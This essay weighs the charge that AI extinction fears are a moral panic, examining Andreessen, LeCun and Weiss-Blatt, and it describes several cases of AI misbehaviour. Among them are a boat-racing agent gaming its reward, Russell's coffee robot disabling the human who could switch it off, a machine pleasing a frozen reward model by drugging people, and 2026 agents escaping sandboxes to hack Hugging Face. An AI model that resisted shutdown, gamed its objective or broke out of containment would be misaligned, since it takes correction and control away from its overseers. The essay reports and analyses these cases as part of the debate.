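# The charge that fear of AI extinction is a moral panic: Andreessen, LeCun, Weiss-Blatt and others

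## What a moral panic is, and Andreessen's essay of 2023

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. People who worry about this risk say that nobody can reliably make such systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and that a system more capable than its makers may be impossible to correct once it goes wrong.

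Two open letters brought the fear of extinction from AI into the news in spring 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May the Center for AI Safety, also a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

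Some skeptics answered that the alarm was a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the threat that set it off. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous in 1972 with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, a study of how British newspapers, police and courts overreacted to scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda set out five criteria for a moral panic: concern about a threat, hostility toward those blamed for it, broad consensus that the threat is real, disproportion between alarm and danger, and volatility, with alarm that flares up and dies down quickly.

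Nobody can judge whether a reaction is disproportionate without some estimate of the real threat. If the chance of extinction from AI is one in a million, the expected loss among eight billion people is 8,000 lives, and two open letters seem excessive. The same letters seem mild if the chance is one in a hundred, because the expected loss is then 80 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War.

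A skeptic who uses the term "moral panic" may mean that the public reaction is excessive, that the people who spread the fear gain from it, or that the danger is not real. Each claim needs its own evidence. Marc Andreessen, who co-created the Mosaic web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made all three claims in an essay on June 6, 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement.

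### A panic for every technology

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) addresses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take people's jobs, deepen inequality and help bad people do bad things. He had Washington in mind, and told the technology writer Ben Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" had arrived there, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. Three weeks before the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged a Senate committee to license the most powerful models.

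Andreessen begins his case by writing that every technology that matters has set off a moral panic, and he names electric lighting, automobiles, radio and the Internet. He refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new inventions. He adds that AI has already had a panic of its own, and links to an article on the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

Andreessen defines a moral panic as a "social contagion" that convinces people a technology will destroy the world or society, and he considers it irrational by nature. The sociologists Goode and Ben-Yehuda require an observer to show that an alarm is out of proportion, but Andreessen includes that conclusion in his definition. He concedes that many technologies have led to bad outcomes, so a panic does not prove that there is nothing to worry about. Given this concession, the history of past panics can support the claim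 that the public reaction is excessive, but it offers little support for the claim that the danger is not real.

The alarm of 2023 gives a mixed result against the five criteria. There was clearly concern, but no consensus. In *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized, it's worse than that*, Meyer (2023) counted at least three camps in the week of Andreessen's essay. The people trying to ward off doomsday held the public's attention, but Andreessen's hands-off position also had force, as did the firmly negative view of the industry that Meyer attributed to Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal.

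Andreessen could have cited a case from that same week as evidence of contagion. Mowshowitz (2023), who takes the extinction risk seriously, describes it in his weekly newsletter, *AI #15*. A US Air Force colonel had described a simulated test in which an AI drone earned points for destroying missile sites and killed the human operator who kept vetoing its strikes. Vice ran the story and it spread fast. The Air Force then said that no such simulation had taken place and that the colonel "misspoke" about a thought experiment. Some people had believed the whole story. Others had asked for confirmation first, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known voice warning of AI extinction, and Mowshowitz had left the story out of the previous week's issue because it seemed too perfect. He graded the overall response "needs improvement". The spread of a false and frightening story among people primed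 to accept it is some evidence of an excessive reaction, though several of the most worried people were among the doubters.

The historical argument is weakest in how it selects its examples. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who posted an annotated copy of the essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology, and if so, where those people are in the Pessimists Archive. Such predictions are easy to find. In the 1920s public-health scientists warned that leaded gasoline would slowly poison city dwellers, and in 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. A contributor to *Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen's Why AI Will Save the World*, a thread on the forum of the effective altruism movement, complains that Andreessen groups AI with technologies that turned out safe and then infers from them that AI is safe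 too. The historical record also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Any surviving civilization will therefore find that all its past warnings of extinction were false, however large the risks it ran.

Some of the alarms that Andreessen counts as false were partly justified. He includes the "outsourcing panic" of the 2000s because by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. Wright (2024), in *Marc Andreessen's Mindless Techno-optimism*, points out that the worry was about jobs leaving high-wage countries for low-wage ones. World totals don't show whether that worry was justified, and outsourcing did hurt many American manufacturing workers.

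A modest but useful part of the argument holds up. People have often feared new machines more than was warranted, so the level of public alarm is poor evidence of danger, and an assessment of AI has to rest on other evidence.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen next asks who is pushing for rules on AI, and borrows a model from economics. "Baptists" are sincere reformers who believe new laws will prevent disaster, while "bootleggers" stand to make money from those laws. In his telling of Prohibition, devout Christians thought alcohol was destroying society, and criminals made fortunes once legal sales stopped. In AI, the Baptists are people who believe in existential risk ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and from open-source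 software, which anyone may use and modify. The bootleggers usually win, he writes, because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. The result is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they were meant to restrain.

Bruce Yandle, an American economist who had worked on regulation in the federal government, published the model in 1983. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in some American states and towns, which was narrower than Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a rule that also made money for the bootleggers. Yandle used the pairing to explain why certain regulations pass, last and take the detailed form they do, not to determine whether alcohol is harmful.

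Andreessen keeps the core of this model. He even allows that the Baptists may be right and still end up as cover for someone else's profit. But he stretches the model when he writes that a cynic would also call some of the apparent Baptists bootleggers, namely those whom universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay to attack AI. Later he says in his own voice that AI-safety experts "are paid to be doomers". Yandle's bootleggers profit from the rule because it weakens their competition, whereas a salaried researcher profits, if at all, from continued interest in the subject, and would hold the same job under a strict law, a lax one or none. That may give the researcher a real incentive to exaggerate (Nirit Weiss-Blatt has made the fullest case about who funds AI-safety groups), but the same is true of anyone employed to study a hazard. Jacobs writes that one of the links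 Andreessen supplies as evidence of people paid to attack AI led to a report from Stanford researchers who had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

Andreessen's recent example of regulatory capture is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. He writes that reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the law and are now "much, much larger". The reformers who wanted a break-up did lose, as the Senate voted down an amendment to cap the size of banks. But the banks' growth is weaker evidence of capture than he suggests. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, grew from about $2.1 trillion in assets at the end of 2010 to about $3.7 trillion at the end of 2022, roughly the same rate as the American economy in current dollars. Dodd-Frank also brought stress tests and tighter supervision, which the big banks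 did not ask for.

Still, the worry about capture is serious, and people on the other side shared it. One was David Krueger, an AI researcher who was then publicizing the names of professors behind the one-sentence statement. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #15* that Krueger feared the effort would end in pure regulatory capture, mainly because nobody yet knew what a useful safety rule would require. If Krueger was right, that is a reason to write the rules carefully, or to wait until someone knows what to put in them, but it has no bearing on whether AI could kill people.

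Andreessen himself writes that identifying the actors and impugning their motives "isn't sufficient", and he promises to consider the arguments on their merits.

### Fear as a category error

Andreessen argues that it is a category error to think AI will decide to kill humanity. A category error is treating a thing as a kind of thing it is not, as when someone asks what color a number is. In his view, evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He says AI is not alive, so it has no wants or goals, and it will not come to life "any more than your toaster will".

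Critics pressed hardest on Andreessen's inference from "not alive" to "no goals". Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm that professes great admiration for Andreessen, singles out that sentence as a dense package of questionable assumptions and complains that he otherwise psychoanalyzes the people who are worried. A chess program is not alive and has no feelings about losing, yet it selects moves that lead to checkmate and will take an opponent's queen to get there. It has a goal in that limited sense, which is all that the fear requires. Developers produce modern AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them to score better on some objective, and the trouble starts when that objective differs from what the developers intended.

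In discussing the drone story, Mowshowitz points to a catalog by the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna of small, well-documented cases in which systems met their stated objective but defeated its purpose. In one of the best known, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. The program had no desires and its owners controlled the computer, but they still did not get the behavior they had in mind. The example refutes the claim that lifeless code cannot pursue something its makers did not intend, but it leaves open whether such a failure could ever become large enough, or hard enough to stop, to be a catastrophe.

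Andreessen's remark about evolution contains a better argument. Animals cling to life because natural selection killed off those that did not. Nothing comparable has acted on software, so there is no obvious reason to expect a machine to protect itself or seek power. AI-safety writers usually answer with instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it achieve the goal. This is the main point in dispute, and Andreessen does not address it in the essay. A reader who commented under one of Mowshowitz's replies did, arguing that plausible AI systems have no incentive to learn such intermediate goals, and that the systems which might, those trained freely by trial and error, were "essentially useless for capabilities today". That was a fair description of 2023. Since 2024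 the leading laboratories have relied heavily on trial-and-error training for models that reason and carry out long tasks, which weakens the commenter's reassurance but does not prove that such models will seek power. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has defended a more technical version of the evolutionary argument.

Andreessen is also inconsistent about what AI is. Jacobs notes that in the same essay he promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" tutor and offers a machine version of infinite love, but insists that AI is only code when he discusses its dangers. The tutor's compassion could be a figure of speech for helpful output, but someone who says that an AI "wants" something could also be speaking figuratively. Andreessen again treats AI as more than an ordinary appliance in a later passage about censorship, where he predicts that it will probably become the control layer for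 everything in the world, and that how it is allowed to operate could matter more than anything ever has.

### The testable hypothesis and the apocalypse cult

Andreessen's second argument on the merits is that the belief in extinction from AI is non-scientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. He says the reply he mostly hears is that he can't prove it won't happen.

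This is a fair complaint about that answer, because "You can't prove it won't" supports every fear equally. The question about the danger zone is also the most useful one in the essay, because any sensible policy needs warning signs. But the demand is too strict if it means that a risk counts only after someone has tested the whole prediction, since nobody can run that experiment for human extinction or all-out nuclear war. Researchers can test the steps on which the prediction depends, and any of those tests could favor the skeptics. They can test whether systems exploit gaps in their objectives, whether they resist correction, and whether their overseers can catch them doing so.

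Mowshowitz (2023), in *The Dial of Progress*, accuses Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen of "isolated demands for rigor", meaning that they hold opponents to a standard they apply to nothing else. Andreessen's essay supports the accusation. He asserts that technology does not destroy jobs "and never will", and that if machines replaced all human labor, new industries would arise to employ people again. He names no result that would make him give up either forecast.

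Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #15* of drafting detailed answers to two posts and then deleting them as beside the point. *The Dial of Progress* instead offers a theory of why intelligent people would argue so badly. According to this theory, Andreessen and Cowen think that public debate can only turn a single dial, toward progress in general or away from it. They think any talk of extinction turns it away from progress, so they argue loudly for progress and neglect the details. Mowshowitz has some sympathy with this and would also turn the dial toward progress, AI included, on any practical margin. The essay also accuses the pair of Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's word for explaining why an opponent is wrong before showing that he is, but its own theory of Andreessen's hidden motives comes close to the same fault. Mowshowitz's proposal for a truce, in which both sides would say what information could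 change their minds, is more useful.

After calling his opponents unscientific, Andreessen says he will question their motives, which he would normally avoid, although he has already been doing so for several pages. He gives three explanations.

One explanation Andreessen gives for the warnings is vanity. He quotes John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He suggests that researchers who build AI and call it deadly are advertising its importance, and he tells readers to watch what they do. Several signatories of the extinction statement did go on racing to build the technology they had warned about. Vanity would explain this, but so would a sincere belief that a more careless rival will build it anyway. Oppenheimer is an odd example for Andreessen's purpose, because the bomb really was dangerous, whatever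 the motives behind his remorse.

Another explanation is money, which repeats his argument about salaries. The last is religion, because Andreessen writes that the "AI risk" movement is a cult in the tradition of millenarianism, the belief that a sudden event will transform the world and that a devout few will bring it about or survive it. He takes Wikipedia's definition and inserts AI terms in brackets, so that the dramatic events are AI bans and airstrikes on data centers, and the reward is a purified world without AI.

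The resemblance is real, since some people in the movement do expect a total transformation soon and have built their lives around it. But Andreessen's own position fits the definition about as well. He expects AI to bring near-utopia if governments let it, and he thinks we have a moral obligation to spread it. He also uses extreme views to represent the movement. The airstrikes come from Yudkowsky, who had written in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center to enforce an international ban on large training runs. Jacobs calls Yudkowsky "scarcely a typical critic of AI". The open letters asked for a six-month pause and for AI risk to be treated as one priority among others. According to a comment in *AI #15*, the people behind the one-sentence statement included the leaders of the biggest laboratories, founders of the field and hundreds of academics. They could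 all be wrong, and some had money at stake, but a Wikipedia entry isn't enough to show that they got the belief from a cult.

### Andreessen's own stake

Andreessen argues that readers should discount what AI-safety researchers say when their income depends on it, and the same rule applies to his own essay. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which publishes the essay on its site, invests in AI companies. In March 2023, less than three months before the essay appeared, the firm led a $150 million investment in the chatbot maker Character.AI. That December it led a funding round for Mistral, a French start-up that releases models for anyone to download. A licensing system that favored the largest laboratories would have hurt investments like these.

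The firm also has political influence. It was a founding backer of Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. The group started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Andreessen is now a member of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), an event notice from the Washington think tank CSIS.

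None of this makes Andreessen a bootlegger in Yandle's strict sense, because a bootlegger profits from a restriction and Andreessen's firm gains mostly from the absence of one. He plainly qualifies in the looser sense used in his own essay, in which a salary is enough. By the same logic, opponents of AI restrictions form a coalition too, with sincere believers in progress as the Baptists and investors as the bootleggers. Wright makes the point in *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*, published in NonZero Newsletter in late 2025, with Upton Sinclair's line about the difficulty of getting a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. But calling the essay wrong because its author is rich would be the genetic fallacy, which judges a claim by its origin. Andreessen's stake is a reason to check his arguments, but it doesn't refute them, just as a researcher's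 grant doesn't refute the case for AI existential risk.

Andreessen has since said less about extinction but has not conceded the point. In October 2023 his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" listed "existential risk" among the names for a decades-long campaign to demoralize society. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that he had jumped the shark. In late 2025, on a podcast with his partner Ben Horowitz and the White House AI adviser David Sacks, he asked whether a few companies, governments or "super AIs" might come to own and control everything. His 2023 essay had dismissed the idea of AIs doing so as a category error. This time he answered that some 600 million people already used AI, so the technology was "hyperdemocratizing". NonZero Newsletter replied that mass adoption would give such power to whoever controls the systems, so it doesn't prove that the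 power will stay dispersed.

In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (April 2026), Andreessen said that utopians and "doomers" alike are too optimistic about how fast things will change. That could be true even if the danger is real. "Agent" is the industry's word for software that pursues an assigned task over many steps. Such software has a goal in the thin sense that Andreessen denied when he compared AI to a toaster. Two months later he spoke with Navin Girishankar of CSIS, a think tank, which had announced the talk as "Beyond P(doom)", after the slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a summary of the conversation, lists productivity, export controls, energy and competition with China among its subjects and names regulation as one of the main barriers to progress, but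 does not mention extinction.

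## Yann LeCun's case that the fear is baseless

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe, and LeCun is the best-known researcher to reject that warning. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs and a professor at New York University, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

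LeCun rarely speaks of a "moral panic". In February 2023, he tweeted praise for a talk by Nirit Weiss-Blatt on how the media and the public react to new technology, and mentioned "the inevitable moral panics" (LeCun, 2023), but the tweet was about generative AI and did not mention extinction. He has been blunter about the fear of extinction, calling it "preposterous" and akin to an "apocalyptic cult" in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview. He later told the Wall Street Journal that the threat was "complete B.S.", as PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* reported. His case rests more on engineering than on sociology, since he thinks the danger is not real because people can build very capable machines safely.

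LeCun comes closest to a sociological argument when he discusses the harm the fear does. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls the talk of extinction "extremely destructive" and says it has left a small proportion of high school students depressed. Angelo (2026), in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*, found no research on how warnings about jobs affect such students, but cited a Gallup poll in which 31 percent of people aged 14 to 29 were anxious or angry about AI, up from 22 percent a year earlier. Distress is a real harm, but it doesn't show that the alarm is out of proportion, since a correct cancer diagnosis also makes people miserable.

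### Language models as an off-ramp

A large language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text in a huge collection of writing. LeCun thinks this method misses most of what an intelligent being has to know. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he compared the data a model trains on with what a child sees. A large model trains on about 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in around 1,000 trillion bytes, fifty times as much. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites another estimate of the nerve's capacity that is only a tenth as large, which would cut the ratio to five, and adds that the useful information is probably far less than the raw bytes. The comparison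 suggests that text is a narrow source, but it doesn't establish how much a machine can learn from it.

LeCun's forecasts about language models have done badly so far. He told TIME that the models were an "off-ramp" from the highway to intelligent machines, and Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reported his prediction that they would be a passing fad. At the end of 2026, systems built around language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs* quotes LeCun saying as late as May 2026 that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results.

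LeCun has a partial defense. In 2023 he claimed only that larger systems and more data would not produce human intelligence, and developers now also train these systems by trial and error and connect them to other software. He still holds that view, and in January 2026 he warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). On a podcast, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, he predicted that the industry would recognize the shift to other methods by early 2027.

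The weaknesses of language models offer only limited reassurance about extinction. LeCun said in 2023 that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). At AMI Labs, he is trying to build such machines using "world models", which learn to predict how the physical world responds to actions, instead of language models. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (Leong, 2023) notes that he agrees with many AI-safety writers that language models are uncontrollable, but thinks they are too weak to be a threat. On that view, there is less reason for reassurance as the models improve.

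### The coffee-fetching robot

LeCun also argues that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do, a point he made with the neuroscientist Tony Zador in a 2019 *Scientific American* article. This is a more careful version of Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals. LeCun says the drive belongs to social animals with hierarchies. Orangutans are clever and mostly solitary, and they don't try to rule anyone.

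The article started an argument on Facebook, which is preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, replied that a machine can behave dangerously without any such drive. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human.

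Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 point, nothing else counts, and the human will switch the robot off with probability p. The robot's expected score is 1 − p if it leaves the button that disables the human alone, and 1 if it presses it, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero. The robot has no ambition or fear of death, yet its highest-scoring plan includes disabling the human. This is a simple example of instrumental convergence, and the same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

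LeCun did not dispute the mathematics, but answered that nobody would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. He compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people. In the example, a safeguard could be a penalty of c points for pressing the button. Pressing then yields 1 − c, so the robot does better to leave the human alone whenever c is larger than p, as it would be with a penalty of 10.

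But the penalty covers only one button. Zador, arguing on LeCun's side, pointed out that an all-powerful robot could protect itself without killing anyone, for instance by putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that this should be avoided too. A robot with the penalty would still gain by shielding the switch or locking the human out of the room, and the designers would have to foresee every such move. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there are too many caveats to write down and that companies have strong reasons to sell a system before the list is finished.

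LeCun also noted that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, which is true of errands but not of an open-ended goal such as making money. He said people could add new terms to the objective when something went wrong, but a machine maximizing its current objective has a reason to prevent that too, since the change would lower its expected score. He proposed building a second AI solely to neutralize the first, and said the second would always win if the two had similar computing power. Bengio doubted that machines could oversee other machines so easily, because the networks researchers already train to judge other networks tend to be biased.

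LeCun wrote that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He took this as proof that people correct bad objectives, while Russell took it as proof that clever people give powerful systems bad objectives in the first place. Both were right, but Facebook could make the correction because the harm built up slowly and the software did nothing to prevent the change. Bengio feared there would be less room for such corrections as machines and organizations gain power, because each mistake would do more harm and leave less time to react.

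Russell's robot example proves that resisting shutdown can be the best plan, but it doesn't show how often real systems will find and follow such plans. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* argued that both sides were confused and that the real question was how probable power-seeking is. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of getting machines' values right and that Russell would not. If getting them wrong killed all eight billion people, the remaining 0.1 percent chance would mean an expected loss of 8 million lives.

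### Guardrails by construction

LeCun set out his design for safe machines in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The machine observes its surroundings, and a world model predicts the outcome of each action it could take. A cost module scores these outcomes, and the machine takes the action with the lowest cost. Engineers would hard-wire guardrails into the system, and LeCun told TIME that it therefore could not, "by construction", produce an output that broke them.

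In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) accepts most of this design and asks what goes into the cost module. LeCun's paper suggests equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity, along with something like empathy, so that the machine would score well when people nearby are happy. Byrnes, who works full-time on AI alignment, points out that the first three already give the machine reasons to seek control. If a low battery counts as hunger and people might refuse to recharge it, the machine does better by securing its own supply of power.

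Empathy is harder, because somebody has to write code that recognizes human joy. The paper gives only a few sentence fragments on this, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would rate video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, a neural network would learn to predict their ratings, and engineers would freeze the network inside the cost module. A machine could then earn a nearly perfect score by strapping people to beds and giving them endless heroin while they thanked it. Planning makes this worse, because the machine searches for whatever scores best and so tends to find the strange cases in which the frozen network is wrong. Even if the guardrail held exactly as LeCun promises, it would only keep the network's rating high, which would not protect people.

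This reply is a stronger objection than the coffee robot, because LeCun can't dismiss it as being about a machine nobody would build. The problem may still be solvable. Byrnes grants that most humans have working social instincts, so some mechanism for them exists, and *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to LeCun's design that might meet the objections. LeCun's paper also requires the built-in costs to be immutable, to prevent a drift into bad behavior. That fits poorly with his assurance to Russell that people would update a machine's objectives whenever those objectives caused harm.

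LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is easier than people think because it resembles writing laws for humans. In April 2023 he argued to Eliezer Yudkowsky on Twitter that corporate law already controls superhuman entities, namely companies. Yudkowsky replied that people combine poorly on hard intellectual work, and he doubted that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every way. If Yudkowsky is right, corporate law shows only that people can control groups of ordinary people, and that they sometimes fail. LeCun himself said in 2019 that the occasional failure to control corporations and governments was a more immediate existential threat than AI.

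### Learning from crashes

LeCun says engineers will eventually fill the gaps in his design. In a passage that Leong reproduces, he says that worrying about superhuman AI now is like worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920, before anyone had built one. Engineers made airliners reliable through decades of refinement, and he expects the same with AI. He concedes that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and airplanes have, but says it will not wipe out humanity. TIME added an editor's note that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers.

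The comparison works only if people survive each failure and can learn from it. Yudkowsky argued in a 2022 essay that humanity has to succeed on the "first critical try", because a machine capable of overpowering everyone would leave nobody to fix the mistake. LeCun replies that a sudden leap to such power is "utterly impossible". So far AI has improved over years, with many small failures, which favors LeCun's picture of gradual learning. But small failures help only if they resemble the large one and if developers slow down when they see them.

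LeCun is confident that developers would stop. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he told reporters in Paris in June 2023, according to Taylor. This requires somebody to notice the danger in time and every capable developer to hold back. Bengio had objected in 2019 that one person acting stupidly or greedily might be enough to unleash a dangerous system. LeCun has since complained, in The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is a "doomer" who nevertheless "keeps working on 'AGI'", meaning human-level AI. If that description is fair, Amodei is a counterexample to LeCun's claim, because he is building a technology he thinks may be deadly.

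### The Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, LeCun argued his case at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. He and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended it. Von Wendt (2023), who openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark, summarizes the positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time. LeCun expected superhuman AI but thought people would keep it docile, and he considered the risk about the same as that of extinction by asteroid. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million, which would mean an expected loss of 80 lives.

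Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, while 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers collected the final votes by email. An early count was 61 to 39, and the final count was 64 to 36. LeCun and Mitchell won because the rules award victory to the side that gains support, although nearly two-thirds of the voters still thought AI was an existential threat. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points is the net shift, and more people may have switched, in both directions. The change may also be noise, since an unknown number of people replied by email.

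The two sides disagreed partly over what counts as a threat. LeCun saw no threat because he expected engineers to solve the problem, whereas Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that someone would solve it. If AI is safe only because talented people work hard to make it so, then some of the concern LeCun calls preposterous is a reason to do that work.

### The agents that got out

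In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing them. It was one of several incidents that year in which agents escaped their test environments. LeCun discussed the incidents with Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, soon after a researcher's resignation had made fear of AI front-page news. He said he was not worried "at all" about extinction and had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, but their sandboxes, the sealed-off systems meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

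Much of this is plausible. His account doesn't require the agents to have wanted freedom or power, and better security might well have contained them. Forlini notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible, and that an OpenAI safety researcher had complained of weak cybersecurity at the labs. After the incidents, people could still investigate and repair the damage, as the comparison with aircraft predicts.

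Yet this explanation undermines LeCun's older argument. In 2019 he said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build superintelligent machines without safeguards, and now he says that leading laboratories designed their safeguards horribly. Agents that carry out an assigned task by means their owners never wanted also resemble Russell's coffee robot, which does exactly what its objective rewards. In the 2019 exchange LeCun was also reassured that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that nobody had a good design for one that could devise new strategies in the real world. Much of that reassurance is gone now that agents can break into another company's systems on their own. The incidents still don't show that a more capable system would escape for good, or that it would kill anyone if it did.

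In the interview, LeCun attacked the people who issue the warnings. He called Amodei "completely deluded" and effective altruism "super toxic", and said its followers inside the laboratories suffer from "paranoia". He stressed that Amodei's sister is married to a co-founder of a large funder aligned with the movement. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and his family ties do not show whether he is right about AI.

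LeCun's charge against Amodei has also changed. In October 2023 he accused Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "fear-mongering" and of seeking regulatory capture, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). In Yandle's terms, that made Amodei a bootlegger, whereas the newer charge that he is sincere but deluded makes him a Baptist. LeCun now also calls the executives' talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If that talk drives customers away, profit is a poor explanation for it.

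LeCun has a commercial interest in the debate. He admitted to TIME that working at Meta colored his opinion "to some extent", at a time when Meta was giving away models that strict rules might have stopped it from releasing. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) describes LeCun's new company as building world models for industry. The company stands to gain if its rivals' language models reach the dead end he predicts.

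## Nirit Weiss-Blatt on the funding and publicity behind the fear

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who studies how the press covers technology, gave the talk that LeCun praised in February 2023. She wrote a book on the "techlash", the public turn against big technology companies in the late 2010s, and has published the newsletter AI Panic since September 2023, according to her website. She writes about the people who issue the warnings, the donors who pay them and the journalists who spread them, and says little about whether or how a machine might escape control.

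*The AI Doomers' Playbook*, which Weiss-Blatt published in Techdirt in April 2023, describes two ways of gaining from fear of AI. She accuses Sam Altman of the first, "AI Panic Marketing", in which an executive calls his product frightening so that investors and recruits will think it powerful. In the second, "Panic-as-a-Business", people sell the warning itself. Her examples are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit known for attacking social media.

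The marketing theory is plausible, but one of her own examples counts against it. She quotes Altman saying in 2016 that he kept guns, gold and gas masks in case of catastrophe, and that his friends discussed an attack by AI as one of the scenarios. At the time, OpenAI was a new nonprofit laboratory with nothing to sell.

She also defines an "AI doomer" by a list of criteria, which include making up extinction scenarios, having no evidence for them and watching too much science fiction. This definition excludes anyone who has evidence, so it assumes what she needs to prove, as Andreessen's definition of a moral panic does.

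A year later she made a more careful case with two policy analysts in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a primer from the Abundance Institute (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024). They write that calling a reaction a "technopanic" does not mean the technology is harmless, but they complain that extreme rhetoric crowds out sober discussion and pushes politicians toward rules that would stifle useful inventions.

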